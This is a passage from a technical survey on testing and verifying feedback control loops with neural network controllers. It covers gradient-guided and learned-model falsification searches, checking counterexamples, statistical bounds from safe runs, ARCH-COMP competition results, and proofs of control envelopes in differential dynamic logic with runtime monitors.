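The method needs the linearisations, but not the plant's equations or the network's weights. Simulink, the block-diagram modelling tool in which industry builds many such systems, can supply these linearisations. The disturbance can take any shape, so nobody has to choose intervals for it in advance.

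The objective these steps reduce is half the squared distance to z*, so its slope shrinks as the distance does. For the car with h fixed at 1, the distance to the obstacle would fall by a quarter at each step, from 0.5 to 0.375 to 0.28 and so on, without ever reaching zero. Increasing h after each success counteracts this.

The main test was a model of a steam condenser with five state variables. Its controller was a recurrent network (one with internal memory), which most verification tools at the time could not handle. The steam flow could vary between 3.99 and 4.01, and the pressure had to stay between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35. Starting from each of three constant flows, gradient descent alone reduced the robustness value from about 0.2 to about 0.0003, then stalled just short of a violation.

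Combining it with a global search solved the problem. Yaghoubi and Fainekos let random sampling or simulated annealing run until it had gone 50 or 30 samples without improvement, and then started gradient descent from there. Each method had 50 attempts of up to 60 seconds:

| Search | Violations found | Mean simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0 of 50 | 600 |
| Simulated annealing | 0 of 50 | 600 |
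| Random sampling with gradient descent | 50 of 50 | 87 |
| Simulated annealing with gradient descent | 50 of 50 | 62 |

The difference is large, but it comes from one plant and one requirement, and the violations were small (about −0.002 on average). The plain searches had lowered the robustness value to only 0.08 and 0.05. On this system, the global search was good at finding a promising region but could not lower the value the rest of the way to a violation. Gradient descent was good at that final reduction but poor at finding the region.

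### Where gradients fail

If the initial set is widened to [0.5, 3.05], the car example shows how a local minimum traps the search. A car that starts at 1 or below never moves, so its robustness value is p itself. Gradient descent from 0.8 therefore moves towards the obstacle and stops at the edge of the initial set, where the robustness value is 0.5. Only cars that start at 3 or above crash, and to reach those starting points the search would have to pass through p = 1, where the robustness value is highest. The usual remedy is to restart from several points, which is why gradients are combined with a global search.

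Saturation is a different problem. A ReLU that is off, or a smooth neuron far into the flat part of its curve, has a slope of zero or nearly zero. If enough of the network is saturated, small changes in its input have little or no effect on its output, and the gradient contains almost nothing but the plant's own contribution. Sensor noise affects the loop only through the network, so the gradient with respect to the noise is zero or nearly zero. The search then can't use the gradient to find noise that would change the controller's action, even if a slightly larger change in the noise would do it.

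Gradients are least useful when the network chooses among discrete actions. The ACAS Xu networks choose one of a few turn advisories, and a small change in the aircraft's position nearly always leaves the advisory unchanged. The gradient through the network is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined where the advisory switches, even though the switch may be what causes a collision. The method of Yaghoubi and Fainekos requires smooth activation functions. For networks that choose among classes, they proposed steering the input towards the boundary where the choice changes, but left this to future work.

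### Learning how trajectories respond

Another way to find the direction of movement is to learn it from example runs. In *NeuralExplorer*, Goyal and Duggirala (2020) train a second neural network, separate from the controller, to estimate what they call inverse sensitivity, the change in the initial state that would shift the state at time t by a given amount.

When the car starts above 1, shifting the start shifts the next position by −0.5 times as much, so the inverse sensitivity is −2 times the desired shift. A start at 2 leads to 0.5. To end at −0.02, the next position must shift by −0.52, so the start must shift by 1.04, to 3.04. The car crashes from there, so the search found a counterexample in one move.

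In a real loop the estimate is imperfect, so the procedure repeats it:

1. Simulate from a random start and pick a target point in the unsafe set and a time t.
2. Compute the gap between the state at time t and the target.
3. Ask the trained network which change in the start would close the gap, and make that change.
4. Simulate from the new start. Stop if the trajectory comes close enough to the target, and otherwise return to step 2.

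The training data are typically 30 or 50 ordinary simulations. Any two trajectories provide an example at every time step, because the difference between their initial states produces the difference between their states at that step. The method therefore needs no derivatives and can treat the plant and controller together as a black box.

Only two of the 14 test systems in this 2020 work had neural controllers: a car climbing a hill, with two state variables, and a quadrotor, with six. After five rounds, the remaining gap was 3% to 12% of the original on the hill car and 2% to 13% on the quadrotor. Goyal and Duggirala used only plotted examples to compare their falsification search with S-TaLiRo, a widely used tool based on random search and optimisation, and gave no success rates. S-TaLiRo was faster in some of the examples.

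The gap to the target often stopped shrinking before it closed. In *NExG*, Goyal, Dewaskar and Duggirala (2022) traced this to the trained network's error, which did not shrink with the requested shift and so can exceed the correction needed near the target. Their new version learns only the direction of the change, and only for small shifts. It covers the gap in several small predicted moves, then runs a new simulation to correct its course.

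With exact predictions, making m small moves between simulations, each covering a fraction s of the gap, would multiply the gap by 1 − sm. For a loop with two state variables, a starting gap of 0.43 and a tolerance of 0.004, this formula gives 45 simulations when sm = 0.1 and 7 when sm = 0.5. The experiment took 52 and 10, respectively.

Goyal and colleagues also prove that the search converges with imperfect predictions, but under conditions that a real loop may not meet. The relative error of the predictions must be smaller than η₁/η₂, where η₁ and η₂ are the smallest and largest factors by which the loop changes the distance between two trajectories by time t. If a loop stretches some distances tenfold and shrinks others to a tenth, the error must be below 1%. This limit applies to the worst error, and the trained networks had mean relative errors of 4% to 17%.

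The theorem also requires that two trajectories never meet, since otherwise η₁ is zero. Even the one-neuron car breaks this condition on a wide enough range, because starting at 0.5 and starting at 2 both lead to 0.5. The proof also assumes that the search may start anywhere, while a real search must stay in X₀.

The experiments, on 20 loops with neural controllers and up to six state variables, went better than these conditions suggest. The new version reduced the gap to between 0.3% and 3.9% of its original size, with 4 to 17 simulations on average. The 2020 version reduced it to between 4% and 23%, with 10 to 30.

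Goyal and colleagues compared their falsification method with S-TaLiRo over 250 runs on each loop, and they report averages rather than success rates. The mean robustness value was negative on 17 of the 20 loops for their method and on 9 for S-TaLiRo. Their method averaged 3 to 34 simulations, and S-TaLiRo averaged 8 to 150. On two of the adaptive cruise controllers, S-TaLiRo used all 150 simulations it was allowed and its mean robustness was still positive, while the new method needed about 15 simulations.

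These counts leave out the 440 simulations used for training on each loop. On one double pendulum, S-TaLiRo took 59 simulations and the new method took 6, so the savings offset the training only after nine requirements of similar difficulty. On the loop where S-TaLiRo needed the fewest simulations, it took 8 and the new method took 4, so offsetting the training would take 110 requirements. The comparison also favours a method that steers towards a point, because the unsafe sets were tiny boxes in the state space. A real hazard such as "closer than 10 metres" is usually much larger and easier to hit by chance.

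An engineer can use S-TaLiRo and the method of Goyal and colleagues together. In one case where S-TaLiRo had found no counterexample after 100 simulations, Goyal and colleagues started from its best run, and their fourth trajectory was a counterexample. However, their method searches only over initial states, and they left disturbances to later work.

### Using the plant model to decide what to ask the controller

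Engineers often have good equations for the plant and none for the controller, which may be a large network or a supplier's sealed product. Yang and Ozay (2021), in *Synthesis-guided Adversarial Scenario Generation for Gray-box Feedback Control Systems with Sensing Imperfections*, built a search for this situation. It works backward from the unsafe set and queries the controller only at a few chosen sensor readings:

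1. From the plant's equations alone, compute a set D of states from which a disturbance can force a violation whatever the controller does. Take D as the current target set.
2. Find a sensor reading y that is dangerous for every possible action. This means that for each action there is some true state compatible with y, and some disturbance, that would lead into the target set.
3. Query the controller at y to learn which action it actually takes.
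4. Compute all the states that are compatible with y and from which this action could lead into the target set. They form the new target set.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the target set overlaps X₀. Then run the loop forward from the overlap, choosing the sensor noise and the disturbances so that each state lands in the next set of the chain.

Sensor noise makes step 2 possible. In Yang and Ozay's smallest example, two states can produce the same sensor reading, but staying safe requires opposite actions in the two states. A controller without memory takes the same action for that reading in both states, so it is wrong in one of them. The method doesn't apply to controllers with memory, which might use what happened earlier to tell the states apart.

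Yang and Ozay prove that each target set under-approximates the true set of states from which a violation is possible, so every scenario the method finds is real as long as the plant model is right. The method may still find nothing when a violation exists, because an unlucky choice of reading can leave the next target set empty. Picking the reading closest to X₀ tends to cause this, so the search picks a compromise between the closest reading and the centre of the dangerous ones. It can also divide the possible actions into smaller groups, which makes the condition in step 2 easier to meet.

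In one test, an object descends towards a wide obstacle and the controller has to steer it left or right. The same algorithm found a violation for each of four controllers, one of them a neural network. In a typical violation, the object is close to the line where the controller's choice changes, and the noise makes it appear to be on the other side. The controller steers it back and forth across the line until it is too late to avoid the obstacle. Gradient-based search misses this kind of failure because the action jumps at the line and is constant on either side.

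Another test used a voltage converter with a rule-based controller. Ten random simulations avoided the forbidden voltage, but the method found a trajectory that reached it. Ten runs are a weak baseline, so the result shows that the violation was not obvious, but not how rare it was. The computation needed for the set calculations depends on the plant, not the size of the network. The exact version handles up to four state variables, and a coarser one can handle ten.

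### Optimal control on a learned model

The search by Kötz and colleagues, from 2026, needs no equations for either part. It learns the motion of the whole loop from the runs it has already made, and then looks for a violation in the learned model, where trials cost no experiments:

1. Run one experiment with a random input signal.
2. Train a neural ordinary differential equation on all the runs so far. This is a network that gives the rate of change of the state, so that integrating it reproduces the trajectories.
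3. Fit a short algebraic formula to the trained network, by an automated search through expressions built from arithmetic, exponentials, sines and cosines.
4. Use an optimiser to find the input signal that minimises the smoothed robustness value under this formula.
5. Apply that signal to the real system. If the requirement fails, return the signal as a counterexample. If it holds, add the run to the data and go back to step 2.

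Step 3 loses some accuracy, but step 4 needs derivatives, and those of a short formula are exact and quick to compute. Step 5 removes spurious counterexamples, each of which also improves the model in a region where it was wrong. In one example, the formula predicted a robustness value of −2.13, and the real run gave −2.01.

Kötz and colleagues tested the method on a simulated magnet that floats above a coil under the control of a neural network. The search variable is the reference signal, which is the position the magnet should hold. Two of the three requirements are that the magnet settles near the reference within two seconds, with a tolerance of about 3% or 4%. The third specifies the movement during the first three seconds in detail. Each search had ten attempts of at most ten experiments each.

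Each cell gives the number of successful attempts out of ten and the mean number of experiments needed. Kötz and colleagues took the other tools' figures from the falsification category of the 2024 ARCH-COMP competition rather than rerunning the tools. Those figures are for the version in which the tools could design the input signal freely.

| Search | 3% tolerance | 4% tolerance | First three seconds |
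|---|---|---|---|
| Kötz and colleagues | 10; 3.0 | 10; 2.4 | 6; 4.8 |
| Uniform random sampling | 10; 38.6 | not available | not available |
| Moonlight (Bayesian optimisation) | 10; 26.8 | not available | 9; 142.7 |
| Ψ-TaLiRo (stochastic optimisation) | 10; 366.9 | 0 | 0 |
| FReaK (learned linear model) | 10; 2.0 | 10; 30.9 | 10; 192.3 |

On the 3% requirement, the two methods in the table that learn a model of the motion needed far fewer experiments than the rest, and on the 4% requirement they are the only ones with a recorded success. This fits the idea that reducing a run to a single score discards much of its information. The third requirement breaks the pattern, since Moonlight, which models only the score, succeeded nine times and needed fewer experiments on average than FReaK. A more elaborate search isn't always better either, since the stochastic optimiser did worse than random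 sampling on the first requirement.

Kötz and colleagues claim savings of "orders of magnitude" over optimisers that do not model the system's motion, but the table supports this for only some of the competing tools. FReaK needed fewer experiments on the first requirement. It also succeeded in every attempt on the third, where the new method failed in four out of ten, though FReaK had a far larger budget. In a second version of the competition, where the organisers prescribe the form of the input signal, ARIsTEO, another tool that learns a model, found violations of the third requirement in seven attempts out of ten, with a mean of 11.4 experiments. Counting experiments also leaves out the time spent on training and optimisation, which is reasonable when each experiment needs real equipment but less so when a simulation takes a fraction of a second.

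The search often needed a second or third round because the optimiser in step 4 had failed to converge, not because the model was wrong. A local optimiser can get stuck, like any gradient method, and the number of constraints grows quickly when a requirement nests one "always" or "eventually" inside another. The method does not yet cover plants that switch between modes. Kötz and colleagues chose the magnet partly because it was the only competition system with several requirements and no switching.

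In the counterexamples for both settling requirements, the reference keeps jumping before the magnet has time to settle. No controller could settle on a target that moves faster than the magnet can follow, so the fault may lie in the requirement or the permitted inputs rather than the network. An engineer who gets this result would probably limit how fast the reference can change and run the search again.

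## Confirming a counterexample and interpreting a search that finds none

Engineers should check that a counterexample is a real violation before redesigning the controller because of it, since falsification tools rely on simulations, which can be wrong. If a search finds no counterexample, what that result shows depends on how the tool chose its runs.

### Replaying the run

The falsification category of the ARCH-COMP competition has checked counterexamples independently since 2021. Participants submit the exact inputs, and a separate program reruns them. Ernst (2021), in *ARCH-COMP 2021*, describes the first attempt, in which many of the problems were unrelated to the systems under test. One invalid result came from a mistyped requirement and another from a copy-and-paste slip. A shared file gave the maximum brake input as 350 instead of 325. The checking program had the wrong time bounds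 for one requirement, so it rejected correct results from other tools.

These cases suggest starting with the simplest checks. The first is whether the initial state and the disturbance are within their permitted ranges and the disturbance has a permitted shape. The second is whether the run still violates the requirement on the full model after someone else has re-entered the requirement from scratch. This second check is essential if the search used a simplified or learned model. In 2021, FalCAuN, a tool that searches a learned finite-state model, reported 49 violations of one requirement, and the checking program confirmed none of them. The team behind another tool, zlscheck, had rewritten every model in a different programming language, so it replayed each counterexample on the original model and discarded any that did not violate the requirement there.

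A replay rarely reproduces the robustness value exactly. In Ernst's data, a change of MATLAB version alone shifted some values by 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻¹⁰. He therefore accepted a reported violation if the replayed value was no greater than a small positive tolerance, which he set for each benchmark.

For the floating magnet with a neural network controller, the tolerance was 0.1, which Ernst calls "somewhat loose". The 3% requirement allows a position error of 0.005 + 0.03|Ref|, where the reference position Ref is at most 3, so the robustness value can't exceed 0.095 even when the magnet is exactly on target. Because this is below the tolerance, any reported violation with permitted inputs would have passed if the constants were the same in 2021 as they are now.

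### Integration steps and control periods

Most plants move continuously, and a simulator approximates the motion in small time steps. The simplest rule, forward Euler, assumes that the rate of change stays constant during each step.

Suppose the network in the one-neuron car reads the position continuously instead of once a second. Above 1, the position then obeys dp/dt = −1.5(p − 1). The solution, 1 + (p(0) − 1)e^(−1.5t), never falls below 1, so the car never crashes. But forward Euler with a one-second step computes the next position as 1.5 − 0.5p, which gives a false crash from a starting position of 3.05. With a half-second step, the car is at 1.51 after the first step and the crash disappears.

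The same crash is real in the original loop, where the car holds each velocity for a full second. This check should change only the simulator's integration step, because the control period is part of the loop itself. Sasaki and colleagues derive the discrete-time versions of their published benchmarks by forward Euler, so a violation found in one of those versions needs to be replayed on the continuous plant.

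The usual procedure is to keep halving the integration step until the robustness value settles. With forward Euler, the change caused by the last halving is roughly the error that remains. If the robustness value is −0.002 and the last halving changed it by 0.0001, the violation is probably real, but if the last halving changed it by 0.01, the step is still too large to tell. The steam condenser violations described in the previous section averaged about −0.002, so they need this check.

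Some plants are much more sensitive than others. For one engine fuel-control requirement, the 2021 checking program confirmed only 22 of the 50 violations reported by the tool falsify. Ernst could not establish why, but he notes that the equations are stiff (they mix very fast and very slow motion) and that small differences between models could explain the gap.

### Between the samples

A tool that evaluates the requirement only at sampled times can miss a violation or report one that didn't occur. For "always" requirements, the smallest sampled value is never below the true minimum, so the tool can miss a violation but not report a false one. For "eventually" requirements, the largest sampled value may be below the true maximum, so the tool can report a false violation.

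Suppose the car must at some point come within 0.1 of position 1. It starts at 2, and its sampled positions are 2, 0.5, 0.5 and so on, none of them close enough. The tool reports a violation, although the car passed through position 1 during the first second. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, give this as one reason some of FalCAuN's results fail validation. Sampling more finely, or computing when the trajectory crosses the boundary, removes the error.

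### Enclosing one trajectory

When a violation is small, an engineer can enclose the trajectory rigorously, as CORA and JuliaReach do. A single starting point has no width, so the enclosure only has to cover rounding and integration error.

Suppose the car starts at 3.05, stored with rounding error ε. Plain interval arithmetic puts its next position at −0.025 ± 2.5ε. Since ε is around 10⁻¹⁶, the whole enclosure lies inside the unsafe set, which proves the crash. A start at 3 leads to exactly 0, so any allowance for rounding makes the enclosure straddle the boundary. It therefore helps to move a counterexample deeper into the unsafe set before trying to enclose it. CORA took 5.6 seconds to establish a violation on the double pendulum and 6.8 seconds on the airplane.

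An enclosure proves that the model's equations lead to a violation, but the equations may not match the real plant. Changing one thing at a time helps to locate the fault. If the violation disappears with a different solver, the simulator is the likely cause. If it disappears when the disturbance is limited to what the hardware can produce, the permitted inputs were too generous. If it survives both changes, and nearby starts also fail, the fault is probably in the loop. (The requirement and the simulator can also disagree with each other, as they did in a highway-driving study discussed later.)

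A near miss that fails the replay can still be useful. Ernst points out that engineers often care about near misses because they show that a design has too little margin.

### What n safe samples show

Suppose a tool draws n starting states independently from some distribution and every run is safe. If a single draw fails with probability q, the chance of n safe draws in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on q is the value that makes this chance exactly 5%:

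q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

A hundred safe runs give a bound of 2.95%, and a thousand give 0.30%. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million safe runs.

In the car example on [1, 3.05], 2.4% of the starts crash. Fifty uniform samples miss all of them 29% of the time. The tool needs 122 samples for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

The 95% confidence level means that if the true failure probability is above the bound, a series of safe runs this long happens at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the loop is safe with probability 95%. Retraining the network restarts the count, because runs of the old controller are not samples of the new one.

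The bound holds only for the distribution the samples came from. Starts drawn uniformly from [2.95, 3.05] crash half the time, while starts drawn from [1, 2.9] never do. If the car mostly starts near 3 in real use, a bound from uniform samples over the whole interval can be far below the true crash rate. Disturbances raise the same problem, though it is less visible, because someone has to choose a distribution for "random" gusts.

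### Why guided runs do not count

An optimiser chooses each run in light of the earlier ones, so its runs are neither independent nor drawn from a fixed distribution. On the car's wider initial set, [0.5, 3.05], gradient descent from 0.8 gets stuck at the lower edge, as described earlier. A thousand safe runs at that edge provide no information about starts above 3, but applying the formula to them would still give a bound of 0.30%.

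Some of the runs in a guided search may still support a statistical bound. In the competition, Ψ-TaLiRo samples 100 points before its guided phase begins. If those points are independent uniform draws and all are safe, the bound is 2.95%, and the 1,400 guided runs that follow can't improve it.

An engineer can also treat each complete search as one random trial. If ten independent searches find nothing, the probability that such a search succeeds is at most 26%, with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to the search tool's success rate and does not limit how many starting states fail.

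### Coverage

Coverage measures show how thoroughly the runs have explored the search space. A simple one divides the space into cells and calculates the share that contain at least one run. With 20 equal cells on [1, 3.05], the top cell spans about 2.95 to 3.05. A safe run from 2.96 marks that cell as covered, so coverage can reach 100% without any run crashing. Finer cells would expose the problem, but even 20 cells per dimension means 64 million cells for six search variables. Coverage helps find neglected regions, but it does not measure the probability of failure.

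A search that finds no counterexample can prove safety if we also know how fast the robustness value can change. If the value is r at one start and changes by at most L per unit of distance, every start closer than r/L is safe too. Above p = 1, the car's robustness value changes by exactly 0.5 per unit. A run from 1.95 has robustness 0.525, so every start within 1.05 of it is also safe, including all of [1, 2.9]. One simulation therefore proves that the car is safe for the first second from every start in the set, and after that the car stands still.

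L is hard to find. It must be a proven upper bound, because an estimate from samples can miss a steep region. A crude calculation adds the plant's slope of 1 to the network's slope of 1.5, ignoring their opposite signs. This gives L = 2.5, and the proof then takes eight runs instead of one. At eight runs per dimension, a six-dimensional initial set would need 262,144 runs. Proving a tight L requires bounding the network and the plant together, which is much the same work as reachability analysis.

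### How the 2026 competition worked

Eight tools entered the falsification category in 2026. Each was supposed to run ten searches for a violation of each requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per search. Most requirements came in a free version, where the tools design the input signal, and a fixed version, where the organisers prescribe its form. For the magnet, the fixed signal is a reference position between 1 and 3 that takes three constant values in turn over 40 seconds.

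The conditions were less equal than one would expect from the rules. Participants ran the tools on their own machines. Ψ-TaLiRo shared one budget of 1,500 simulations among all the requirements of a model, and its team submitted no new results, so its 2026 figures are those from 2025. CRLFal, a new entrant that uses reinforcement learning to build the input piece by piece, stopped after 100 simulations. ATheNA's team studied each model and wrote a hint for the tool for each requirement. Khandait and colleagues declare no winner, which seems right given these differences.

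### The magnet with a neural network controller

The table covers the fixed version of the two settling requirements. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) supplies the figures for the earlier year. Each cell gives the number of successful searches out of ten, then the median number of simulations in those searches.

| Search | 3% tolerance, 2025 | 3% tolerance, 2026 | 4% tolerance, 2025 | 4% tolerance, 2026 |
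|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 10; 158 | 10; 158 | no entry | no entry |
| ARIsTEO | 10; 89 | 10; 114 | 2; 62 | 4; 216 |
| ATheNA | 10; 46 | 10; 40 | 3; 940 | 1; 305 |
| ForeSee | 10; 117 | 10; 133 | 8; 230 | 5; 1,066 |
| FReaK | 10; 25 | absent | 10; 472 | absent |
| GLLMPro | absent | 10; 113 | absent | 10; 160 |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | 10; 83 | 10; 83 | 0 | 0 |

The 3% requirement is easy to falsify. Random sampling found a violation in every search, after 277 simulations on average, so roughly 0.36% of the permitted signals violate it. Most guided searches needed modestly fewer simulations. In the free version, some guided searches did worse than random sampling. Random sampling again succeeded in all ten searches, while ARIsTEO succeeded in three.

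With the tolerance relaxed to 4%, only GLLMPro succeeded every time in 2026. It gives a large language model (OpenAI's GPT-5) the requirement and the robustness values so far, prompts it for new inputs, and simulates them. This is a strong result for such a simple method, but the benchmark has been public for years and the prompts kept its original signal names, so the language model may have been trained on it.

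The medians leave out failed searches, so they make tools that rarely succeed look more efficient than they are. ATheNA succeeded once and ForeSee five times, yet ATheNA has the lower median, 305 against 1,066. If every failed search used its full budget, ATheNA ran about 13,800 simulations per violation found, ARIsTEO 2,600, ForeSee 2,300 and GLLMPro 170.

Ten searches are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely. ForeSee's successes fell from eight to five between the two years, although its description and settings did not change. Five successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 81%, so the drop may be due to chance.

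The checking program did not confirm ARIsTEO's and ATheNA's results on the magnet. Khandait and colleagues looked into this in 2025 and reported that manual inspection showed the counterexamples were correct and the error was in the program. The program's developer had left the competition, and nobody had time to find the bug. The 2026 table still lists these results as unvalidated.

### Requirements that only some tools falsify

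The contrast is sharpest for a car with an automatic gearbox and no neural network, whose speed must stay below 120 for 20 seconds. In the fixed version, random sampling found no violation in ten searches. If each search used its full budget, that makes 15,000 safe runs and gives an upper bound of 0.02% on the failure probability under random sampling. GLLMPro found a violation with its first simulation in all ten searches, presumably by holding the throttle open and leaving the brake alone. The two results are consistent because random pedal movements almost never produce such a run, although a driver in a hurry easily could.

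Another magnet requirement, which specifies the movement during the first three seconds, shows that more freedom can make a search fail. No tool that tried the free version in 2026 found a violation. Random sampling found violations of the fixed version in eight searches out of ten, and every signal allowed in that version is also allowed in the free one. The fixed signal stays constant for the first 13 seconds, so only one number affects the outcome. In the free version, a tool may vary the reference during the first three seconds, so it has far more signals to search.

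The steam condenser has a longer history:

- In 2021, three tools violated the free version in nearly every search. S-TaLiRo, using a global search with gradient descent, and zlscheck, which also uses gradients, succeeded 50 times out of 50, and Breach succeeded 48 times.
- In 2025, FReaK was the only tool to succeed. It found a violation in all ten searches, with a median of 29 simulations, and the checking program confirmed them all.
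- In 2026, none of those four tools took part with the same method, and nobody found a violation.

Tools found violations for the condenser in earlier years but not in 2026, because the list of entrants changed, so the 2026 results alone don't show that the condenser is safe. In the fixed version, which holds the steam flow constant for 1.75 seconds at a time, no tool has reported a violation in any of the three years. That signal may be too coarse to cause one, or every search may have missed it, and the results don't show which.

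### Guarantees from a fitted model

Part-X, an alternative search method within Ψ-TaLiRo, can estimate the share of the search space that violates the requirement even when a search finds no counterexample. It divides the space into boxes, fits a probabilistic model of the robustness value in each, and concentrates new runs where the sign of that value is still unclear. It then uses the models to compute 95% confidence bounds on the violating share. This can use far fewer runs than random sampling, but the accuracy of the bounds depends on the accuracy of the fitted models.

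These estimates also depend on how the tool describes the input signal. For the magnet's 3% requirement, Part-X estimates the violating share at between 48% and 88% with the free version of the input and between 0% and 14% with the fixed version, although the plant, network and requirement are the same in both.

Some of the bounds can't be right. One gearbox requirement is that the car must stay in second gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. In the fixed version, Part-X found violations in all ten searches but still reported an upper bound of zero on the share of inputs that violate the requirement. Random sampling on the same version needed 74 simulations on average to find a violation, which suggests a share of about 1.3%.

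Part-X also reports zero for the free version of the steam condenser, where FReaK found violations in every search. Part-X joins evenly spaced values with a smooth curve, and perhaps it reports zero because no such curve violates the requirement, even though other permitted signals do. Khandait and colleagues publish the bounds without analysing them in depth. Until someone explains the zeros, an engineer who needs a failure probability is better off with independent random samples and the 3/n rule.

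## Proving a control envelope and checking the network against it

Safe runs cannot prove that a loop stays safe forever, and reachability-based tools rarely cover more than a few hundred time steps, according to *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026). Theorem proving can cover unlimited time by using an inductive invariant, but a theorem prover applies logical rules to formulas, and a controller with hundreds of neurons becomes a formula far too large for this. In *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, Mitsch observes that copying a network verbatim into the model typically makes an unlimited-time analysis infeasible.

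The safety proof can be split into two steps. First, a person writes a control envelope, which is a rule that permits certain actions in each state, and proves in a proof assistant that the plant stays safe as long as every action obeys the rule. A network verifier then shows that the network takes only permitted actions. Neither step has to handle both the network and the equations of motion. Teuber and colleagues call this method VerSAILLE (Verifiably Safe AI via Logically Linked Envelopes).

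An envelope usually permits many actions in the same state, so one proof of the envelope covers every controller that obeys it. If engineers retrain the network, they repeat only the check that the network obeys the envelope.

### A logic for programs that move

The proof about the plant needs a language that can describe both a controller's decisions and physical motion. Differential dynamic logic, or dL, does this with hybrid programs, which Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, builds from a few parts:

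| Program | Effect |
|---|---|
| x := e | sets x to the value of e |
| x := ∗ | sets x to any number at all |
| ?Q | continues if Q is true and otherwise discards the run |
| x′ = f(x) & Q | moves x along the differential equation for any length of time during which Q stays true |
| α; β | runs α and then β |
| α ∪ β | runs either α or β |
| α∗ | runs α any number of times, including zero |

Several of these programs leave a choice open, and a safety proof has to cover every possible choice. dL uses open choices to represent things nobody can predict, such as what the driver in front will do. An engineer can also use them to specify only the limits on the controller's decision.

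The box formula [α]P is true in a state if P holds after every run of α from that state. The diamond formula ⟨α⟩P is true if P holds after at least one run. A typical safety claim has the form A → [α∗]S, which means that if the loop starts in a state where A is true, S is true after any number of cycles. Because a differential equation may stop at any moment, "after every run" includes every moment between two control decisions, so a collision between decisions would not be missed.

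A dL formula is valid if it is true in every state, so a valid formula must state every assumption it depends on. Platzer's example is a bouncing ball that starts at height H. The claim that the ball always stays between the ground and H isn't valid without further assumptions, because someone could throw the ball upward from H. The claim becomes valid if the ball starts at rest, gravity pulls downward and the bounce adds no speed.

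Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, use dL to describe a car much like the one in the earlier sections. It has position p and velocity v, and its controller runs at least once every T seconds:

T > 0 ∧ p > 0 → [(v := ∗; ?(p + Tv > 0); t := 0; {p′ = v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T})∗] p > 0.

The first two programs in the loop are the envelope, which permits any velocity that would leave the car clear of the obstacle after T seconds. The rest is the plant, in which the car moves at the chosen velocity while a clock t limits the motion to T seconds.

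### The loop invariant

A proof of A → [α∗]S needs a formula J that describes an inductive invariant. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, state the conditions it must meet:

- A → J, so every initial state is in the invariant.
- J → [α]J, so one cycle that starts in the invariant also ends in it.
- J → S, so every state in the invariant is safe.

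For the car, J can be p > 0 (with T > 0 as a fixed background assumption). The first and last conditions then hold trivially. The proof of the middle condition uses dL's axioms to break the program into smaller parts. The formula [α; β]P becomes [α][β]P, and [?Q]P becomes Q → P. An assignment of an arbitrary value to v becomes "for all v". A differential equation with a known solution becomes "for all times t", with p replaced by the solution, here p + vt.

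The remaining statement, which contains no program, is that if p > 0, then p + vt > 0 for every v with p + Tv > 0 and every t from 0 to T. This is true because p + vt lies between p and p + Tv, which are both positive. Algorithms can decide any statement of this type, in which the only operations on real numbers are addition and multiplication.

KeYmaera X is the theorem prover for dL. The user typically supplies the invariant and a proof script, and the program applies the axioms and passes the remaining arithmetic to a decision procedure. KeYmaera X can also find some invariants automatically.

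The proof covers more than the original car. The controller may run at irregular intervals, as long as no interval exceeds T.

### Differential equations without solutions

Substituting the solution works for constant velocity, but many plants have equations with no closed-form solution. For these, a dL proof uses the rate of change instead. To prove that a quantity stays positive, it is enough to show that it starts positive and that its rate of change is never negative.

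Cruise control shows how this works. Suppose a car follows another that drives at constant speed. Let p be the gap between them, s the speed at which the gap is closing and b the rate at which the following car brakes, so that p′ = −s and s′ = −b. The strongest possible braking is B. A driver who brakes that hard needs a distance of s²/(2B) to stop the gap from closing, so a natural invariant is

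2Bp − s² > 0.

The rate of change of the left side is 2B(−s) − 2s(−b), which equals 2s(b − B). Under full braking b = B, so this rate is zero and the margin stays constant. A margin that starts positive therefore stays positive. The calculation does not use a formula for p or s as a function of time.

The same technique works for a swinging pendulum, whose equation has no solution in elementary functions. If θ is its angle, ω is its angular speed and ω′ = −sin θ, then the rate of change of ω²/2 − cos θ is zero, which is enough to prove a limit on how high the pendulum can swing.

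When the car brakes less than fully while the gap is closing, the margin shrinks, so the envelope must make sure that enough of it remains at the next decision. Teuber and colleagues always permit full braking. They permit any other rate b only if

2B(p − Ts + T²b/2) > (s − Tb)²,

which is the invariant evaluated T seconds later. If the gap would stop closing before then, its smallest value comes partway through the interval, so the envelope also requires s² < 2bp.

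In their experiments T is 0.1 seconds and B is 100. With a gap of 10 and a closing speed of 40, full braking needs a distance of 8, so the state is in the invariant. Coasting for 0.1 seconds would leave a gap of 6, so the envelope forbids it, but it permits any braking rate above about 47. (Teuber and colleagues write these conditions with signed relative speeds, and their formulas don't all use the same sign for acceleration. They also print the invariant with ≥ instead of >, which would include states where full braking stops the car exactly at contact.)

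### Turning the envelope into a test of one action

An envelope is a program with open choices, while a network verifier needs a plain formula about inputs and outputs. ModelPlex, a method by Mitsch and Platzer, derives this formula, which is the controller monitor. It writes x for the old values of the variables and x⁺ for the new ones, and starts from the question of whether the envelope could have produced the change:

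⟨envelope⟩ (x = x⁺).

The axioms for the diamond then remove the program, much as the axioms for the box did above. For the car, the question becomes whether some v exists with p + Tv > 0, v = v⁺ and p = p⁺. The only candidate for v is v⁺, so the answer is

p⁺ = p ∧ p + Tv⁺ > 0.

In words, the controller must not change the position directly, and the velocity it chooses must pass the envelope's test. The formula has no programs or quantifiers left, so checking an action takes a few arithmetic operations. ModelPlex also produces a proof that the envelope permits every action that satisfies the monitor.

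Mitsch and Platzer designed monitors for use while a system is running. They explain that checking the safety requirement itself would not be enough, because software can catch an error and try something else, but a physical system cannot go back in time. Suppose the one-neuron car is at p = 3 and its network chooses a velocity of −3. A check of p > 0 passes at first and fails only when the car hits the obstacle. The monitor's check fails before the car moves, because 3 − 3 is not above zero.

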